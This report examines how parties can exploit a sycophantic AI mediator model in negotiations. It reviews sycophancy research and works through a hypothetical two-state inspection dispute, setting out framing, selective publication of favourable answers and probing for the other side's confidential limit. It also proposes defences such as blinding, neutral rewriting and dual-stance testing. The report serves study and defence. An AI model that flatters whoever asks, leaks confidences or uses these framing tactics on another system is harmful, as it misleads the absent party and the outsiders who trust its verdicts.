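# How negotiating parties can exploit a sycophantic AI mediator, and how to prevent it

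## AI mediators, sycophancy and the parties' reasons to exploit it

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Mediators handle divorces, commercial lawsuits, workplace quarrels and talks between states. Researchers have recently begun to give the job to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this report, a party is a side in the negotiation, including the delegation that speaks for it. A mediator model is a language model that helps rival parties reach agreement but has no power to impose one. The operator is the body that configures and runs the model on behalf of all the parties.

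Language models tend to side with whoever is talking to them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In an ordinary chatbot, it mostly harms the user, who gets flattery instead of advice. A mediator model talks to both parties, often in conversations the other party cannot see, so its sycophancy toward one party can harm the other, and a party that notices the tendency can exploit it.

### What a mediator does

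An arbitrator, like a private judge, hears the parties' arguments and makes a binding ruling, whereas a mediator has no power to rule. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, and found that they rely on persuasion and trust because they lack that authority. Either side can leave, and a mediator who loses one side's trust has no other way to influence the talks.

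Mediators do much of their work in private sessions with one party, which human mediators call caucuses. Golann writes in *Mediation Advocacy*, a handbook for lawyers, that most of the hours of a typical business mediation are spent in them. In private, the mediator can ask a blunt question ("Could you actually pay this?" is one interviewee's example) without humiliating anyone, and a party can concede a weak point without the other side hearing it.

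A party can also tell the mediator its reservation point, the worst terms it would still accept. It would be foolish to tell the other side, who would then offer nothing better. But a mediator who knows both reservation points knows whether a deal is possible, which neither party can know alone. Experienced lawyers hold something back even from the mediator, as Golann notes, and mediators expect them to.

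Mediators differ on whether they should give their own opinion of a dispute. Some only facilitate, which means they set the agenda, ask questions, summarise, and leave the substance to the parties. Most of the divorce and workplace mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed work this way. Others also give assessments, meaning judgements on the merits, such as whether a proposal is fair or a claim well founded. The business and small-claims mediators in the same group were more directive, and six of the 21 said they offer recommendations. Golann describes an old expectation among litigators that when bargaining stalls, the mediator will give each side a "dose of reality" about its legal arguments and perhaps suggest terms. He also says parties should settle before they start whether the mediator may give an opinion on the merits without their consent.

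That clause matters much more when the mediator is a model. An assessment is the only thing a mediator produces that a party can take away and show to someone else, and a purely facilitative mediator produces few of them. Some human mediators would like to hand assessment over to AI. Sixteen of the 21 interviewees were interested in AI that could help the parties test their expectations against reality. One divorce mediator said that people overestimate their chances and that she is not allowed to tell them so, but an AI could give them a probability. Another mediator had a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the figure became an anchor, and the talks stalled around it. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people give weight to a number from a machine even when they are free to ignore it.

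### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model favours the views or interests of the person it is talking to more than the evidence warrants. If a party's proposal is fair, a mediator that calls it fair has made no mistake. A test that counted all agreement with a party as sycophancy would therefore fail honest mediators as well as sycophantic ones.

The best-known measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which put three sets of personal questions to 11 language models and counted how often they endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. The first set held about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged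 that the poster was. The third held about 6,500 statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases.

Those quarrels are roughly like a private session, because one side tells its story and asks who is right while the other side is absent.

According to the article's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which press accounts have reported both as 49% and as 49 percentage points. The 49 is probably the average of the percentage-point gaps on the three sets (48, 51 and 47). People endorsed the user in 39% of the ordinary advice questions, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%. But the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, lists rates for all 11 models, which average about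 87%. That is about 48 percentage points above the human rate, and more than double it. On the Reddit set, the human rate is zero by construction, so the 51 cannot be a relative increase.

The press accounts that wrote "percentage points" were therefore correct, and the true effect is larger than the abstract makes it sound. There are also reasons to discount it a little. The advice figures count only replies that took an explicit stance, and for most models the researchers excluded well over half of the replies as neutral or implicit. When they counted every reply, most models still endorsed users more than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not. The human baseline reflects American norms, and Reddit's in particular. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator cannot assume the same gap in a current model.

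Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the rest. The first group rated themselves 25% more in the right than the second and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no neutral condition, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattering version and how much from the critical one.

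Two smaller findings bear more directly on mediation. The flattering version mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than a tenth of its replies, and participants could not tell that it was flattering them. They called it "objective" and "fair", and their written reflections mentioned its objectivity about as often as those of people who had talked to the critical version (7% against 8%). A party can thus leave a flattering private session sincerely convinced that it has heard a neutral verdict, and can exploit the mediator without intending to.

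Models can become sycophantic through training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like it. People like agreement, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back. If raters share that preference even slightly, training can make the model regularly sycophantic.

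That common explanation is probably too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user's claim was correct. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on anonymous models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. On the same kind of claim, raters in the collection with the smallest overall gap slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. "Our demand is only fair"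 is a moral claim of this sort, so it matters whose ratings were used to train the mediator.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy. Developers often use a second model to grade answers during training. When the grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness or social harmony, a small model trained under them agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose instructions played those values down. After training, placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. The study did not involve negotiation, but a mediator model works under much the same condition if each private session starts with the party's identity, brief and earlier messages in its input, and operators have good reasons to include that information.

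### Language models already mediate between real people

The closest thing so far to a working mediator model comes from Stanford. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs, by text chat. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they made. In the other group, GPT-4.1 intervened after the pair had made a deal.

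The mediation had two stages. First, the model interviewed each party separately and in confidence. It was given the agreement and the chat transcript but not the party's secret instructions, so it had only the information about them that the party chose to share. Then a second instance of the model used the agreement and both interviews to draft a revised deal. Each party accepted or refused separately, and the revision took effect only if both accepted. Otherwise the original deal stood, so neither party had to accept terms it liked less.

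Both parties accepted the revised deal in 65 of the 75 pairs that received one. In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair both refused. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a 7-point scale, against 4.90 in the control group (a difference of 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). Participants also rated their agreements 0.71 points fairer and were more inclined to believe that the other side was content. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms the parties had left out, such as payment dates, who would handle the transfer and what assurances the seller would give. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any term besides the price.

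Older software for improving finished deals did far worse. In one earlier study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals had room for improvement improved them.

Yang and Nyarko acknowledge their study's limits. They tested one stylised scenario in a short online experiment with small stakes (three dollars, plus a bonus of up to three more), and they measured how satisfied people said they were, not what the new terms were worth to them. The two groups filled at different speeds, so completion times were not quite balanced. The control group had no conversation after its deal, so part of the gain may come from the attention, a wish to please the experimenters, or hearing the word "win-win".

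It matters more for the question of exploitation that the participants had very little reason to try it. Parties normally hide information because both sides share the gains from disclosure while the party that discloses bears all of the risk. Yang and Nyarko avoided this problem by placing disclosure after the price was fixed. A buyer with an urgent product launch hides the deadline while the price is open, since the seller would hold out for more, but revealing it once the price is fixed is harmless and may even help. The instructions also told participants that they were not competing with each other for the bonus. A model mediating live talks has neither protection, because the price is still open, the parties are rivals, and whatever one of them reveals can still hurt it. The trust participants placed in the model does carry over. Yang and Nyarko read the high acceptance rate as a sign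 that people saw the model as a neutral intermediary and not as another player with its own interests, and a party that can sway the mediator can take advantage of that trust.

In a second experiment, described in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a bitter dispute over a basketball jersey, with a novice human mediator, a mediator built on GPT-5, or no mediator. The AI mediator calmed negative emotion significantly better than the human novices and proposed more trade-offs, though its advantage in joint gains was only marginally significant. Because the angry buyer was also an AI, the experiment gives some evidence of a model's skill at soothing one human but little about whether it can stay even-handed between two people who both want it on their side.

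### Exploiting a mediator is older than AI

Good lawyers have long treated the mediator as somebody to use. Golann, a law professor and mediator, recalls a colleague saying admiringly of a litigator, "He moved me around like a chess piece!" Golann's handbook explains how lawyers do this. *Effective Mediation Advocacy*, a set of training slides (Golann and Kimbler, 2018), advises them to ask the mediator to present their proposal as her own, to "certify the fairness" of a proposal, and to tell them about the other side's attitude and intentions.

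The first two rest on what psychologists call reactive devaluation. People distrust an offer because it comes from their opponent, but consider the same offer seriously when it comes from a neutral. Golann illustrates this with a supplier whose antifreeze had allegedly wrecked a construction company's trucks. The company wanted €1.5 million. The supplier's lawyer wanted to offer a discount on diesel and no cash, and suggested that the mediator tell the company the discount was his own idea. The mediator refused, and Golann thinks this was probably because he would have lost his credibility with the company by lying. The lawyer later added a little cash and got an excellent settlement anyway.

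The third instruction is to use the mediator as a source of information about the other side. Golann suggests questions such as "Do you think they can go to €125,000?" He concedes that such questions make it hard for the mediator to both keep confidences and help the sides communicate, but says this is no reason for a lawyer not to ask them.

In an exercise on the slides, a plaintiff publicly demands $240,000 but has told the mediator in private that he would settle for $175,000. He authorises her to offer $225,000. The defence lawyer hears this offer, announces that the plaintiff will never go below $200,000, and starts to pack up. If the mediator says nothing, the talks may end over a misunderstanding that only she can see. If she says "I wouldn't leave just yet", the defence learns something about the plaintiff's real figure. Leakage is confidential information that a listener can infer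 from the mediator's answers, refusals or proposals, so it can happen even if she never states the number.

None of this is misconduct. Golann tells lawyers that they cannot expect a mediator to take sides, and he warns that a lawyer who asks about the opponent gives the mediator licence to talk about the lawyer's own client in the next room. But human mediators have a reason to limit the practice. The mediator in the antifreeze case refused because he needed the other side to keep believing him. A model has no career to protect, so any restraint has to come from its training and the operator's instructions, and sycophancy weakens that restraint by inclining the model towards whichever party is asking.

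Unlike the lawyers in these stories, some parties do not want a settlement. Richmond (1998), in *Devious Objectives and the Disputants' View of International Mediation*, argues that scholars of international mediation are too quick to assume that disputants have come to compromise. They may instead want time to regroup, an ally, a way to save face, a long process that puts off damaging concessions, or legitimacy for their negotiating position. Richmond calls these "devious objectives". His article offers a theoretical framework and does not measure how often states behave this way. A favourable assessment from a neutral AI mediator would suit the aim of legitimacy very well, because even a state that never meant to sign could publish it.

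Garcia Ayala and colleagues heard about a domestic version of this problem from four of their mediators, who complained of lawyers sent to posture or to prolong the case. In a design exercise, they then imagined, but did not build, an AI aid that would chart each side's position and the zone where agreement was possible. They concluded that it would backfire in such cases. The aid would plot a bad-faith demand in the same way as a sincere one, making it look respectable, and the human mediator could remove it only by visibly taking sides.

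No published study appears to show a party exploiting an AI mediator's sycophancy in real talks. Human negotiators' motive for doing so and models' sycophancy are both well documented, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Two states and a number

Suppose states A and B are negotiating an agreement that would let A inspect sites on B's territory. They have settled everything except the number of on-site inspections per year. A wants many and B wants few. B's reservation point is the highest number it would accept rather than have no agreement, and it is a whole number from 1 to 32. B has told the mediator model this number in a private session, but A knows only the range. Each side can consult the model as often as it likes, and neither sees the other's conversations.

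A wants the model to call its proposed number of inspections fair, because B's allies, the press and A's own parliament might listen to a neutral mediator when they would not listen to A. A also wants to know the most inspections B would accept, so that it can demand exactly that many. B may want the model's endorsement just as badly, for a lower number.

A can exploit the mediator in three ways. In framing, A chooses the wording, order, emphasis and omissions of its question so that the model judges twenty inspections reasonable, when a plainer question would have drawn a less favorable answer. In selective release, A asks repeatedly, publishes the answer it likes as the mediator's neutral endorsement and withholds the others. In probing, A seeks information instead of approval and keeps asking what B might accept until the model's answers, refusals and proposals reveal B's ceiling.

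## How a party's wording can tilt the mediator's assessment

State A's delegation wants the mediator model to call twenty inspections a year reasonable. It might open its private session like this:

> We are the delegation of State A, and we are convinced that twenty inspections a year is reasonable. Four years ago B concealed a site from inspectors. B says that twenty is too many. We say that anything less would leave the agreement unverifiable.

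It might also write this:

> One state proposes to inspect sites on another state's territory twenty times a year, and says fewer inspections would leave the agreement unverifiable. The other state says twenty is too many. It concealed a site from inspectors four years ago, and they have visited that site twice since and found nothing more. Each inspection closes a site for about three days. Is twenty reasonable, too many or too few?

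The first message may be entirely true, but it differs from the second in five ways: A asserts its view instead of asking, says it is convinced, identifies the proposal as its own, puts its case after B's, and leaves out two facts that help B. Researchers have studied all five changes, but hardly ever in a negotiation. Their test questions concern hobbies, health, family quarrels, trivia bets and lawsuits, so their findings probably predict the direction of each effect on a mediator better than its size.

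### Asserting instead of asking

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports the most carefully controlled experiment on phrasing. It began with 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. For each question, a language model wrote ten assertions about the same point, phrased as bare statements, beliefs or convictions. The beliefs and convictions came in the first person ("I believe") and the third ("the user believes"), and every assertion came in an affirmative and a negative version. Together, the questions and assertions made 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded every answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement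 and similar faults.

Answers to questions scored close to zero, while those to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Half of the assertions denied what the other half affirmed, so the models' own opinions cannot easily explain the gap.

The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Twenty-four per cent of a 15-point scale is 3.6 points, which seems large given the median score of 1 across the study. A plain question also contains no opinion to agree with, so a grader looking for excessive agreement is likely to find less of it in the answer. This may explain some of the gap, rather than any change in the substance of what the models said.

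The second half of the experiment is more useful to an operator because it compared remedies. In one, a model turned the assertion into a question and passed only the question to a second model, which answered it. In another, a single model did both steps. Dubois and colleagues compared these with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" and with a control that had the model repeat the input. In their statistical model, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy, the control scored 1.13, the instruction 0.51, rewriting by one model 0.16 and rewriting by a separate model −0.55. Rewriting by a separate model probably did best because the answering model never saw the assertion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only a little (from 1.42 to 1.19), and the plain instruction worked better.

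An operator can copy the two-model arrangement by placing a rewriting model between the parties and the mediator. Given A's slanted message, the rewriting model might pass on "Is twenty inspections a year reasonable, given that B concealed a site four years ago?" The question no longer expresses A's conviction, but its choice of facts is still one-sided. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could subtly alter what a user meant. That would be a serious problem in talks where delegations argue over single words, so a party should probably approve the rewritten question before the mediator answers it.

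Plain instructions can also help. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them significantly colder towards users. That may be acceptable in a human adviser, but a delegation may withdraw if the mediator seems cold to it.

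### Sounding certain

Of the assertions that Dubois and colleagues tested, bare statements drew the least sycophancy (−0.14). Beliefs ("I believe") drew much more (0.72), and convictions ("I am convinced") drew only slightly more than beliefs (0.82). The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary for general readers suggests that models infer how committed users are and agree more with the more committed ones.

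Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that confident wording does not always draw more agreement. He put 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to taking a job, to 106 models that could answer only yes or no. In 103 of them, wording like "Luna is the better choice, right?" drew less agreement than "Luna is the better choice, maybe?", by an average of 27 points. The newest models in five of six families also agreed less often with the "right?" version than with a plain question.

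Parikh concludes that recent models' resistance to leading questions depends on the wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which reveals the same preference without "right?" at the end, agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the plain question, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the choice. A model that discounted leading questions would give the same answer however the user phrased them, and none of the 106 did.

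Both studies found that stating a commitment draws agreement, which is the finding that matters most for A. They disagree on whether more confidence always draws more agreement. A's slanted message states a conviction and doesn't end with "right?", a form that worked in both experiments. If a tester had tried only "Twenty is reasonable, right?", the same mediator might have passed the test.

Parikh's plain questions were not neutral either. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. The figure fell to 31% when the question named both cats, and rose to 71% for "Should I go with Luna?", because a model can approve either of two options as good enough. The word "reasonable" in A's message creates the same problem. A mediator could honestly endorse both positions, telling A that twenty inspections are reasonable and B that six are. The neutral version avoids this by asking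 whether twenty is reasonable, too many or too few, so that an answer in A's favour is also an answer against B. An operator can require questions in that form without changing the model.

### Saying which side is one's own

A model's verdict can depend on who tells the story, though the change doesn't always favour the teller. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports an experiment on 2,939 quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole. A model retold each quarrel without changing the conflict, and four other models judged the originals and the retellings. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unchanged text again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%, and many of those verdicts went from blaming one person to blaming both or neither.

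Verdicts were least stable when a model had first judged that nobody was at fault. Of those verdicts, 54% flipped in at least one retelling, compared with 9% when the model had first blamed the other person. In most disputes that reach a mediator, both sides have valid points, so these disputes probably resemble the no-fault group.

The required answer format mattered more than anything in the story. When the models had to choose from a fixed set of verdicts, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story and could reply freely, that fell to 9.2%, and they offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The exact figure is uncertain because another model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and human raters doing the same task agreed only moderately, but the drop is still large. A delegation that asks for the mediator's "thoughts" on its proposal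 is likely to get a kinder reply than one that asks for a finding, and the operator should decide which of the two the mediator gives.

None of the prompts for these quarrels specified anything the absent person would lose because of the model's answer. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, made the loss explicit by describing a bet between the user and a friend on each of 100 factual questions, which had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The model had to say who won, so siding with a user who was wrong meant denying the friend a win. Each question came in four versions, with the user right or wrong and speaking first or last, and each model answered every version 50 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the user as the winner.

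| The user's position | Correct share | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, speaks first | 100 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Right, speaks last | 100 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| Wrong, speaks first | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Wrong, speaks last | 0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

Carelessness alone would produce about as many mistakes in the user's favour as against. Gemini wrongly gave the user the win in 12.5% to 23.9% of cases and wrongly withheld it in 1% to 11%, so it leaned towards the user, as did GPT-4o on balance. Claude and Mistral leaned against the user. Claude almost never favoured a user who was wrong, but about one time in six it denied the win to a user who was right. Ben Natan and Tsur call this bias against the user "moral remorse" and guess, without testing it, that it comes from human raters who rewarded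 fairness during training.

The over-correction disappeared when there was no bet and the user simply asked "Am I right?" about an answer given to a friend. It seems to have depended on there being a visible loser. If so, A would do better with some models by describing the inspections as a technical matter and never mentioning the burden they place on B.

A mediator that over-corrects for sycophancy, judging a proposal more harshly when the party asking says it is its own, is no safer than a sycophantic one. A delegation that noticed this could present its own proposal as its opponent's to get a more favourable assessment. The mediator would also penalise honest parties for saying who they are. A test for bias must therefore detect bias both for and against the party asking. The obvious safeguard is blinding, which removes any sign of which party is asking from the model's input.

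### Speaking last

In the same table, all four models sided with a party more often when that party spoke last, including the two models that leaned against the user overall. When the user was wrong, moving their claim from first to last raised Gemini's rate of siding with them from 12.5% to 23.9%, and GPT-4o's from 17.9% to 24.5%. In a version with two friends and no user, Gemini and Mistral still favoured the second speaker, by about 7 and 3 percentage points, so sycophancy doesn't explain all of the effect.

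These are old models, and the evidence is weaker than the number of trials implies. Ben Natan and Tsur ran them at a setting that makes answers nearly deterministic, so repeating a prompt 50 times gives nearly the same answer each time, and the effective sample is the 100 questions. Their abstract also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their methods section lists Gemini 2.5 Flash. But order is easy to control, so an operator can act without a precise estimate. One party's case has to come last in any message, and in the neutral version above it is B's. The operator can run each request in both orders and treat the assessment as unreliable if the answers differ.

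### Leaving facts out

A mentions in its message that B concealed a site, but leaves out the two clean inspections since and the three days of closure that each visit causes. Omissions are harder to deal with than the other kinds of slant, because rewording the message cannot supply the missing facts.

The mention of concealment probably helps A as well. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a story raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. The most effective of the additions meant to shift blame onto the other person was that they had done this kind of thing before. This is not necessarily a fault in the models, since a record of concealment is relevant evidence that a fair mediator should weigh, but it becomes a problem when the mediator has no other evidence.

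A client's first meeting with a lawyer is the closest setting to a private mediation session that anyone has tested at scale. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote each case's facts twice, once as the client believed them and once as the court found them. About two thirds of the facts in a typical case were in dispute. A simulated client told its version to a model playing the lawyer, which could ask questions for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. Three models graded the memo against both versions.

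Two of the scores are fact coverage, which measures how many of the facts the model collected, and fact resolution, which measures whether the memo also corrected or qualified them in line with the court's record. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.84 on coverage and 0.58 on resolution. Zhang and colleagues treat high coverage with low resolution as the sign of sycophancy in a legal setting, because the model has recorded the client's story without testing it.

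In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 built its analysis on the client's belief that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy had promised the bonus. Its memo scored 0.10 for resolution but 0.95 for coverage. It also scored 1.00 for fidelity, which measures whether the conversation supports the memo's claims, so a check for invented facts would have found nothing wrong.

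In another case, the client gave Kimi-K2.6 short, evasive answers about whether a published photo had been masked and where an online report had come from. The model resolved both points in the client's favour, treating the photo as identifiable and the report as fabricated, although the client had established neither. A delegation might therefore gain by being vague as well as by being selective.

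*DLawBench* does not prove that the models were sycophantic. Each model heard the case from only one client, so a low resolution score could also come from poor legal reasoning, and the experiment has no version with the opposing client to distinguish between these explanations. Lawyers, unlike mediators, are also supposed to look for their client's best argument. But a mediator that gives A an assessment before hearing B has also heard only one side, and it has less justification than a lawyer for favoring A.

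Models could guard against omissions by asking for the missing facts, but they often don't. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which models silently assumed values for omitted facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. A model that reasons better may just produce a better argument from incomplete evidence.

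Checking an account against a list of expected facts seems to catch omissions better than asking a model whether the account is complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared these two methods on clinical notes. A clinician reviewed ten notes on which the methods disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which finding, and sided with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the idea transfers easily to mediation. Before the talks, both states could file a common list of relevant facts, and the mediator could check every request for an assessment against it.

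The list will not cover everything. Suppose B has told the mediator in confidence why it hid the site, and the reason is innocent. If the mediator ignores this, it gives A an assessment it has grounds to think is wrong. If it takes the reason into account, its answer may reveal to A that B confided something. So the mediator may have to decline to assess the point.

### Testing the opposite stance

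If the mediator tells A that twenty inspections are reasonable, it may have reached that view on the merits, or it may agree with everybody. A's conversation looks the same in both cases, so the only way to tell is to have someone put B's view to the same model and check whether it agrees with that too.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 25 topics. One prompt stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed, and a separate prompt did the same with the contrary opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and mostly disagreed that movies are better than books, so it had a stable preference. A test that used only the first prompt would have counted this as sycophancy. On seven other topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides, at an average rate of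 93%. The prompt had cast it as a friend having a casual chat and asked it not to give a balanced analysis, which must have encouraged this, so the method is more useful here than the rate.

Larger models have done something similar with real disputes. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, models judged a quarrel as told by one person and then as told by the other. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models took whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. That figure may overstate the problem, because sometimes neither person is to blame. As *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the test, the model can say only whether the person telling the story was in the wrong, not that both people are blameless, and clearing each in turn counts as sycophantic.

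The inspection question avoids this difficulty if the two stances exclude each other. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the mediator tells A that twenty is reasonable, and *q* the share in which it tells B that twenty is too many. Since twenty cannot be both, a mediator whose view does not depend on who is asking must have *p* + *q* ≤ 1. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, then A's delegation heard "reasonable" in 90% of runs and B's heard it in at most 30%, so switching the speaker changed the share of "reasonable" verdicts by at least 60 percentage points. The merits were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The sum was about 1.86 on Buchan's seven topics.

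This test only works if both delegations' messages contain the same facts. Otherwise, different answers may be due to different evidence rather than wording. Because the facts must be the same, the test also cannot detect omissions. If neither message mentions the two clean inspections, the mediator can give A and B the same wrong answer every time.

Buchan's experiment also shows that reducing sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree with true statements. He calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it agreed and when it disagreed, and used it to push the model towards disagreement while it wrote. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with plainly true statements also fell by 14%, and the model became less willing to say that the Earth is round. An operator who measured only how often the mediator agreed with a party would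 miss this second effect.

### Newer models and sceptical users

However, some evidence suggests that newer models are less sycophantic. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent models scored so low on one established sycophancy test that it could no longer distinguish between them. An operator might reasonably ask whether the problem will be gone in a year.

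Progress has not been steady, though. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. In *FIGS*, the current models were still often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt.

One could accept that models are sycophantic but still doubt that this does much harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and forecasting. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

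The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings, and the gap between people with opposing leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. With that version the moderating effect disappeared, but people still did not end up further apart than those who decided alone.

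This is good evidence, with a proper control group, and it should reassure anyone worried about ordinary users, but it is less reassuring about A. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were trying to make good decisions, and in many of the tasks they earned more for doing so, which gave them a reason to notice the arguments against their own view. A's delegation has already made its decision and wants a text that it can show to other people, so the slant of the text is what matters. The experiment supports the worry about slant. When the researchers sent the chatbots fixed opening messages that differed only in which way the user was leaning, an argument was about 23 points more likely to appear in the first reply if it supported the user's leaning.

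Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people know chatbots flatter and give their advice less weight accordingly, which fits their finding that regular users of AI moved further from their leanings than others did. A's parliament and B's allies cannot make that adjustment, because they would see the mediator's assessment without the message that produced it and could not tell how much of the answer came from the wording. Even people who have seen the whole conversation can miss the slant. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described a flattering model as objective.

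Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. Scores elsewhere have fallen, probably because they measure something different. Dubois and colleagues' graders looked partly for flattery and reluctance to disagree, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments on each side. A developer can train a model to flatter less without making its choice of arguments more balanced. One-sided arguments are more useful to A than flattery, because an assessment that sounds measured makes a better endorsement than one full of praise.

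A low average score also describes how the model responds to users who are not choosing their words to influence it. A delegation that wants to influence the mediator needs only one wording that works, and if the mediator runs on a publicly available model, the delegation can test wordings on its own copy before the talks begin. The operator therefore needs to know how far the most favourable wording a delegation can find will move the answer, which none of these experiments measured.

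## Making the assessment independent of who asks

An operator cannot anticipate every wording a delegation might try, but it can keep the model's input from revealing which party is asking. A sycophantic model then has no basis for favoring that party.

To state the aim exactly, let *F* stand for the facts of the dispute together with the question about them, and let *y* be any verdict the mediator might give, such as "twenty is too many". The assessment is independent of who asks if, for every *y*,

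*P*(*y* | *F*, A asks) = *P*(*y* | *F*, B asks)

If the facts stay the same, each verdict must be equally likely whichever party asks. The condition is about probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so one pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence that the asker's identity matters. The verdict must also describe the proposal, since "you are right" means opposite things to A and B.

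*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, defines sycophancy in nearly the same way. A model is sycophantic if it changes its answer to suit the user when two prompts mean the same thing but reveal different user preferences. A mediator must meet a stricter condition, because its answer must not move toward the user's preference or away from it.

The over-correction that Ben Natan and Tsur found in two of their four models also makes the assessment depend on who asks. Suppose A wants twenty inspections a year and B wants fewer, and the mediator always tells A that twenty is too many and B that twenty is reasonable. A can pose as B by writing, "The other side insists on twenty inspections a year, and we find that excessive", and then publish the mediator's defence of twenty.

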